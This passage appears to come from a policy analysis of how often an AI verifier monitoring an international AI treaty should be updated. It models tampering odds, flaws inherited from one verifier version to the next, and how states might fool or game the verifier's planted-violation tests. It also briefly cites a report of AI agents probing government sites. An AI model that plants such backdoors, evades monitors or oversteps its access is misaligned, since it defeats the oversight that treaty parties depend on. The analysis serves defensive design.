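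The chess experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides some independent evidence on small steps. Burns and colleagues had the weakest model label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This worked substantially better than going directly from the weakest to the strongest. In preliminary tests, however, the same approach helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Small steps helped where plain training worked across small gaps but failed across large ones. On the preference task, plain training did badly even across fairly small gaps, so there was little to gain from splitting a large gap into smaller ones.

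Engels and colleagues tested single links and multiplied the results, which is correct only if the links are independent. They note that dependencies between links could make errors accumulate or partly cancel out. Independence is the most important assumption for a verifier, because a flaw that gets past one check may help weaken the next.

### Independent and inherited flaws

Suppose each update carries a chance *q* that someone tampers with the new version without the parties noticing. The long-run effect on the verifier depends on whether the resulting flaw survives the next update.

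If the parties vet every version without help from the previous one, a compromised version stays in service only until it is replaced. Each version has the same chance *q* of being compromised, so the expected share of time under a compromised verifier is also *q*. Updating every six months instead of every two years doesn't change that share unless it changes *q*.

An *inherited compromise* is different. If a compromised version trains or approves its successor, and the flaw always passes on, the verifier stays compromised from then on. The chance that it is still clean after *n* updates is

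(1 − q)ⁿ

At a *q* of 10%, the chance falls by half after ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or about 6.6 updates. That takes 3.3 years with an update every six months, or 6.6 years with yearly updates. If the parties could reduce *q* to 2%, the chance would take about 17 years to fall by half with six-month updates.

The next table shows the difference over five years when *q* is 10%. The original version is clean, and either ten successors serve for six months each or five serve for a year each.

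| | Update every six months | Update every year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of time compromised, independent vetting | 10% | 10% |
| Expected share of time compromised, inherited flaws | 41% | 26% |
| Chance that the last version is clean, independent vetting | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the last version is clean, inherited flaws | 35% | 59% |

The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often a hostile state could tamper with such an update undetected. But the comparison between the rows doesn't depend on the exact value. Frequent updates are much riskier when each version relies on the one before.

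Even with independent vetting, a single compromised version can do lasting harm. Engels and colleagues use the same half-life formula for a situation where one failure means permanent loss of control. The equivalent for a treaty is milder, but if a state needs only one period with a blind verifier to complete a forbidden training run, replacing the verifier later doesn't undo the run. Even if no flaw is ever inherited, the chance that at least one version is compromised within five years is 65% with ten updates and 41% with five. Keeping the records and replaying them through later versions would at least let the parties discover the violation afterwards.

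The evidence on whether a new verifier would inherit the old one's flaws is mildly reassuring for ordinary mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although their training rewarded copying. But they warn that students can easily pick up systematic errors that are simple to learn. A deliberate flaw would probably be of this kind, since "approve everything from this data centre" is a much simpler rule than the scattered mistakes of a weak model. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to imitate their supervisors better than the ones they tested did, so their results may be too optimistic.

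*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) offers a partial remedy for bias in the teacher. The method compares the weak model before and after its final training and favours answers that this training made more likely, rather than using the weak model's answers directly. Students trained on these answers did better than those trained in the usual way. The method could filter out noise and some biases from before the final training, but it would emphasise a bias that someone had introduced during that training.

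In practice, vetting would be neither completely independent nor useless against inherited flaws. Let *r* be the chance that a compromised version gets a clean successor, because the parties detect the flaw or the new training happens to remove it. In the long run, the share of time under a compromised verifier is

q / (q + r)

When *q* is 10%, this share is 10% if *r* is 90% (the independent case), 33% if *r* is 20%, and 100% if *r* is zero. Raising *r* from 20% to 50% would halve the share to 17%. To achieve the same reduction by preventing tampering, the parties would have to cut *q* from 10% to 4%.

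They can raise *r* without giving up the old verifier's help. They could start each successor from a new base model instead of retraining the old weights, have people check a random sample of the labels, and reserve the final tests for examiners from both sides. They could also keep the original version and compare every successor with it as well as with its immediate predecessor. If each version differs from the last on a further 1% of cases, always in one state's favour, no single update looks alarming, but after ten updates the verifier could differ from the original on up to 10% of cases.

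## How often should the verifier be updated?

Each update reduces the parties' trust, but the longer they wait, the further the verifier falls behind. Two simple models can help them choose an interval. Both are illustrations that use invented values for these two harms, so they are more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for setting a date.

### Weighing updates against ageing

In the first model, each update costs the parties *C*, a single number for all the trust costs. Being behind costs them *k* per year for every ECI point of gap. The frontier advances *r* points a year, and the parties update every *T* years. If certification took no time, the gap would be zero just after an update and *rT* just before the next one, or *rT*/2 on average. The total cost per year is then

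C/T + krT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2C/(kr))

Let *C* be 1, so that the cost of one update is the unit for all costs. If *k* is 0.5, the harm from staying one point behind for two years equals the cost of one update. With *r* at 15 points a year, the best interval is √(2/7.5) = 0.52 years, or 6.2 months. If updates cost four times as much, the best interval doubles to 12.4 months. If instead the frontier advances twice as fast, the interval shrinks to 4.4 months.

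A certification delay of *D* keeps the verifier another *rD* points behind for as long as it is in use. This adds *krD* to the yearly cost whatever the update interval is, so the best interval doesn't change.

| Interval | Updates, per year | Ageing in service, per year | Total without delay | Total with six months of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.00 | 0.94 | 4.94 | 8.69 |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.88 | 3.88 | 7.63 |
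| 12 months | 1.00 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 8.50 |
| 24 months | 0.50 | 7.50 | 8.00 | 11.75 |

In this example, six months of certification adds a loss of 3.75 a year, almost as much as updates and ageing add together at the best update interval. Faster certification would reduce that loss, but more frequent updates would not.

The delay leaves the best interval unchanged only if every additional point of gap does the same harm. If the harm instead grows with the square of the gap, scaled so that a ten-point gap does the same harm as before, the best interval is 6.1 months without a delay and 4.2 months with a six-month delay. The parties should replace a verifier sooner when it enters service well behind, because each further point of gap then does more harm.

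Owners of machinery face a similar trade-off. *Physical assets replacement* (2012) explains that the longer a company keeps a machine, the lower its capital cost per year and the higher its maintenance cost, and that the best time to replace it is when the sum of the two is lowest.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for deployed models whose data change over time. In its formulation, the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining divided by the cost of errors, just as only the ratio *C*/*k* matters in the formula above. One test used a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. With perfect foresight, the lowest-cost schedule had no retrainings when the cost ratio was 0.9 and an average of between five and six when it was 0.1.

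They also proved a limit on how many updates can be worthwhile. Suppose the parties could update on any of *N* dates, an update costs α, and a version one step newer reduces the loss per period by at most *L*. The best schedule then has no more than N − √(α/L) updates. With ten half-yearly dates and an update that costs 25 times *L*, the limit is five. If the verifier ages steadily, the best number in this example is one, so the limit is loose. It is most useful when it is below one, because the parties then know not to update at all.

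To set the ratio, the parties need to measure missed violations and inspections in the same unit. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) uses errors as the unit. An operator who would accept 150 more wrong answers to avoid one training run values that run at 150 errors. Each state could similarly decide how many more missed violations it would accept to avoid one more inspection.

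The best interval will probably differ between the two states, but under the formula a compromise adds fairly little to the cost of updates and ageing. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises that cost by only 25%. If the best interval is 6 months for one state and 12 for the other, an interval of eight and a half months raises the cost by only 6% in each. For the same reason, an estimate of *C*/*k* that is wrong by a factor of four has a limited effect. Regol and colleagues found that their method also still worked well when they gave it the wrong ratio.

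### A verifier with an expiry date

In the second model, the verifier is useful until the gap reaches *G* points and useless afterwards. The frontier takes *G*/*r* years to advance that far, and certification uses up the first part of this time. The verifier's service life is therefore

G/r − D

With *G* at 10 points, *r* at 15 and six months of certification, the verifier expires eight months after the freeze, so it serves for only two. GPT-5, the earlier example, would have served for about as long, because the frontier's lead over it passed ten points about two and a half months after it would have entered service.

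If the frontier advances 30 points a year, the verifier expires after four months, two months before it could enter service. At the present rate, a verifier that starts far enough behind the frontier also expires before it could enter service. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below the frontier on release, which leaves 4.8 points before it reaches the 10-point limit, or less than four months.

The parties can avoid gaps in coverage with a two-month service life by preparing several versions in parallel. If they freeze a new version every two months and each takes six months to certify, three are in certification at any time while a fourth is in service. This schedule requires six inspections a year, and in the first model, updates and ageing would then cost 6.6 a year, 71% more than at the best interval. If the parties can certify only one version at a time, continuous coverage requires a delay of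 at most *G*/(2*r*), which is four months in this example.

Preparing versions in parallel cannot help when *r* is 30, because every version expires before its certification ends. The parties would have to certify faster, start with a more capable model, make the verifier's task easier or slow progress at the frontier.

The two models can also conflict. If certification takes six months and the verifier is then used for 6.2 months, the gap reaches about 15 points before each replacement. If the verifier stops being useful at a gap of 10 points, the parties cannot use the first model's interval and have to update more often, at a higher cost.

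### Planned replacement and sudden failure

The first model treats ageing as a gradual loss, but a verifier may also fail suddenly when someone finds a trick that reliably fools it. Maintenance engineers have a standard formula for equipment that can fail at any time. The owner replaces a unit at age *T* or when it fails, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs *c_p*, and one after a failure costs *c_f*, which is higher. If *R*(*t*) is the chance that the unit still works at age *t*, the long-run cost per year is

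[c_p R(T) + c_f (1 − R(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

The numerator is the average cost of a replacement, and the denominator is the average time between replacements. According to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), exactly one replacement age is best if the risk of failure keeps rising with age without limit. If the risk is the same every month, planned replacement achieves nothing, because the new unit is just as likely to fail as the old one.

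Suppose the risk that someone finds such a trick starts at zero and rises steadily, so that 39% of versions would fail within a year. The parties should then replace the verifier after 8.7 months if a failure costs five times as much as a planned update, or after 5.7 months if it costs ten times as much.

The formula assumes that the parties replace the verifier immediately after it fails, which requires them to notice the failure. Unlike a pump, which usually stops pumping when it fails, a verifier that someone has learned to fool continues to report compliance. Regular testing therefore matters as much as the planned replacement age.

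Unlike most equipment, a verifier becomes obsolete without wearing out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes something similar for computing hardware: operators often replace working chips because newer ones do more work per watt.

### Measured inputs and guesses

Only *r* among the inputs to these models is measured directly, and the measurement is of general ability rather than skill at deceiving verifiers. The parties can use approval times for cryptographic modules and Open Skies cameras as a guide to *D*, but nobody has certified an AI verifier for a treaty. *C*, *k* and *G* are guesses. The 6.2-month and two-month figures therefore depend on assumptions, and other reasonable assumptions would give anything from a few months to more than a year.

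The shape of the decline is also a guess, and it affects when to replace even ordinary structures. In *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025), two ways of modelling deterioration gave best replacement ages of 45 and 59 years. Changing the level at which an asset counts as failed also changed both ages, much as changing *G* changes a verifier's service life.

Flaws that pass from one version of the verifier to the next are a reason to update less often. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of introducing a compromise that does 10 units of harm a year, where one unit is the burden of a single update. With independent vetting, the expected harm is 1 unit a year regardless of how often the verifier is updated, so the best interval stays at 6.2 months. If flaws are inherited and last three years on average, each update adds an expected harm of roughly 0.1 ×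 10 × 3 = 3 units. This raises *C* from 1 to 4 and doubles the best interval to 12.4 months.

But if the verifier expires after two months of service, the parties cannot choose to update less often. If each new verifier inherits the flaws of the old one, the chance that the verifier is still clean after a year of six updates is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Parties that have to update this often should not let the old verifier train or approve the new one.

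### Separate schedules for separate tasks

Updating the whole verifier on a single schedule would be wasteful because it falls behind faster on some tasks than on others. The table applies the first model to three parts of the verifier, with *C* = 1 and *r* = 15. The values of *k* are again only illustrative.

| Part of the verifier | Assumed *k* | Best interval | When to update sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
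| Fixed-rule checks | 0.005 | About 5 years | Someone finds a bug |
| Bounded judgement | 0.125 | 12.4 months | A new trick works even after the parties describe it in the reference data |
| Open-ended judgement | 0.5 | 6.2 months | Detection of planted violations falls |

For the fixed-rule checks, five years is more of an upper limit on the time before a routine review than an expiry date. The risk of a bug in a program that compares hashes doesn't rise much from one month to the next, so the parties gain little from replacing the program before it fails. Instead, they should have a repaired version and an emergency procedure ready. They can change the numbers the program uses, such as the limit on training operations, much more often by updating the reference data.

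Hardware may need to be planned furthest in advance. Scher and Thiergart point out that states can update some verification mechanisms over time, but many depend on hardware that is slow to replace, such as security features built into AI chips. They also think that highly capable AI could make even trusted cryptographic methods vulnerable. The parties should therefore build more security into these parts than they need at first.

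These schedules require the verifier to be built as separate parts. In a single system, everything would have to be updated as often as the part that ages fastest, so the fixed-rule checks would lose their track record every six months even though nothing was wrong with them.

Open-ended judgement falls behind fastest, but frequent updates may not help it much. The first model assumes that a new version recovers everything the old one lost. If newer AI models are only slightly better at judgement, a new version might recover only a quarter of the loss. The benefit of updating then corresponds to a *k* of 0.125, and the best interval is again 12.4 months. The parties would have a poor verifier however often they updated it, and would do better to require evidence that is easier to judge.

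One of Scher and Thiergart's more ambitious ideas is a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would run repeated experiments on a state's model, and even fine-tune it, to find out what it can do. A state might not trust a rival's staff with that much access. The bot would need to be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate, and its competence would become outdated as quickly as any part of the verifier. Scher and Thiergart do not expect any current mechanism to withstand superintelligent AI. If such AI appeared, the parties would need new mechanisms rather than more frequent updates.

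### A calendar, an index or a test

The parties also have to decide what starts an update. The simplest trigger is a date. Both states can prepare for it, and neither has to accuse the other of anything. But fixed dates work only as well as the parties can predict when the verifier will need updating. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared retraining at a fixed interval with retraining whenever the estimated loss from an outdated model passed a threshold. On data about airline delays, both methods had costs 5 to 6% above the lowest possible. On electricity prices, where change was less regular, costs were 8% above the lowest possible with the threshold and 64% above it with the fixed interval.

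With a fixed update schedule, a cheater also knows when the verifier will be at its oldest. A developer could schedule a forbidden project for the last weeks before an update, or hold back a new system until just after the parties have chosen the next version. To make this harder, the parties could pick the exact update date at random within an agreed range. Either state can still delay the update by refusing to approve the new version. An expiry date for the old version would press both states to agree, but the state that wants less monitoring might be happy to let it expire.

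The second possible trigger is a rise in a capability index such as the ECI. Unlike a calendar, it would respond if progress accelerated. But certification takes so long that the trigger would have to go off early. For a replacement to be ready when the gap reaches 10 points, the parties would have to freeze it six months before, when the gap is only 2.5 points. A single model's score can be off by more than that, so measurement error alone could set off the trigger or hide a real rise.

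Developers can also influence the index. A developer that wants to avoid an update can keep its best system unreleased or make it score badly on benchmarks. A state that wants an update, perhaps because it has planted a flaw in the verifier's next version, could train a model specifically to score well. The parties would also depend on an outside institute that might revise its method or stop publishing.

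Even a real rise in the ECI may be irrelevant to the verifier, since the index doesn't show which abilities improved. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the agency's pricing model is out of date, but retraining it would not improve the answers customers get.

The third option measures what the parties care about most directly. Every few months, each state uses its newest systems to create violations, plants them among honest cases and counts how many the verifier catches. If it catches 270 of 300, its detection rate is 90%, and the 95% margin of error is

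1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 30 cases for each of ten methods of cheating, the margin for a single method is almost 11 points, so the test can show a general decline much better than a new weakness of one kind.

Suppose the parties agree to update the verifier if it catches fewer than 85% of 300 planted violations. If its true detection rate is still 90%, chance will trigger an unnecessary update in less than 1% of tests. If the true rate has fallen to 80%, the test will miss the decline about 2% of the time. The parties should consider the cost of an update when they choose the threshold. Regol and colleagues found that methods that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data, regardless of cost, retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

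The test's main disadvantage is that it detects a decline only after it has happened. If the overseen system gains 190 Arena points a year, the faster of the earlier estimates, and each point of general ability adds one point in the oversight game, a verifier's detection rate falls from 90% to 80% about nine months after the freeze. If certification of its replacement only begins then, the rate will have fallen to 70% by the time the new version arrives. It would be better to start preparing new versions on a fixed schedule and use the test to decide when one enters service. A failed test could then bring the change forward by months.

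States can also manipulate planted cases. A state that opposes an update can plant crude violations and withhold its best methods, while a state that wants an update can plant violations that nobody could detect from the available evidence. To guard against undetectable cases, inspectors from both sides can confirm beforehand that the evidence reveals the violation. Deliberately crude cases are harder to prevent, but the parties can score each state's cases separately. If the verifier catches 99% of one state's planted violations and 81% of the other's, the first state is either holding back or has much weaker systems.

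The parties can also learn how to cheat from a test. If each state plants 150 violations, the verifier catches 90% of them, and the state finds out which ones it missed, each state learns 15 tricks that work. The test should therefore run on a sealed copy of the verifier that reports only totals. A state could still plant 150 variants of one trick and learn from the total whether it works, so the agreement also has to limit the number of cases per method. If a state refuses to submit any cases, the verifier can be updated on a fixed schedule instead.

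### Holding the frontier to what the verifier can check

The parties could slow the frontier instead of updating the verifier to keep up with it. If the frontier advanced only 5 points a year, the verifier in the second model would last 18 months instead of two months, and the best interval between updates in the first model would be 10.7 months. If the frontier stopped, the verifier would never need an update to keep up with capabilities.

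A less drastic rule would forbid any system from being more than *G* points ahead of the verifier in service. Suppose the parties certify one version at a time and freeze the next as soon as the last enters service. Each version must then remain adequate for a period of 2*D* after its own freeze, first in certification and then in service. The frontier can therefore advance at most

G/(2D)

per year. With *G* at 10 and six months of certification, that is 10 points a year, two-thirds of the present pace. If certification took four months, the limit would be 15 points, and developers would not have to slow down. They would have a strong reason to help make inspections faster.

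AI companies began to discuss slowing down in 2026, though not in connection with a treaty verifier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training that summer. At 15 points a year, the whole frontier advances about 0.6 points in two weeks, compared with 7.5 points during six months of certification. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). That condition resembles the rule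 above, but OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met.

Not everyone accepts the need for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

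Competition is a more specific objection, which even supporters of a halt take seriously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

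The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes much further than a pause for certification, since it would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A rule that keeps systems within *G* points of the verifier has the same problem, because a developer may discover only after training that a new model exceeds the limit. In practice, the parties would have to translate the rule into a limit on training operations, with a safety margin.

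The draft has several ways to revise its limits:

- The head of its technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Each member has a veto.
- The technical body can test models trained within the limits, to find out whether the limits need to change.
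- If monitoring of a training run reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause.
- A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may need to be shorter.

Any plausible certification would take longer than thirty days. At the present pace, the frontier advances little more than one point in that time, so an emergency limit could protect an outdated verifier while the parties prepare a new one. But either state can end the limit after a month by withholding its approval.

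The three-year review would be far too slow if research continued as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 between reviews. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, and acknowledges that this is controversial. Even this would not stop progress entirely, since people can find new ways of prompting that make old models more capable.

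If the parties pause only after the verifier fails, the system it can no longer check may already be in use. Scher and colleagues reject a similar argument for waiting because nobody can reliably tell in advance when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments also have to control how people use it.

Slowing the frontier also depends on verification, because a secret training run could produce a system far beyond what the verifier was certified to judge. But verifying a limit on training operations mainly requires fixed-rule checks, which age slowly. These checks could therefore protect the parts of the verifier that depend on judgement, as long as the parties also find any undeclared data centres.

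Tying the limit to certification would give the state whose companies are behind a new reason to stall. It could raise one objection after another to the next version of the verifier, and its rival's companies would have to wait. A deadline after which the limit rises automatically would prevent this. But then the state that is ahead could let the deadline pass, and its companies could train systems that the old verifier cannot check.
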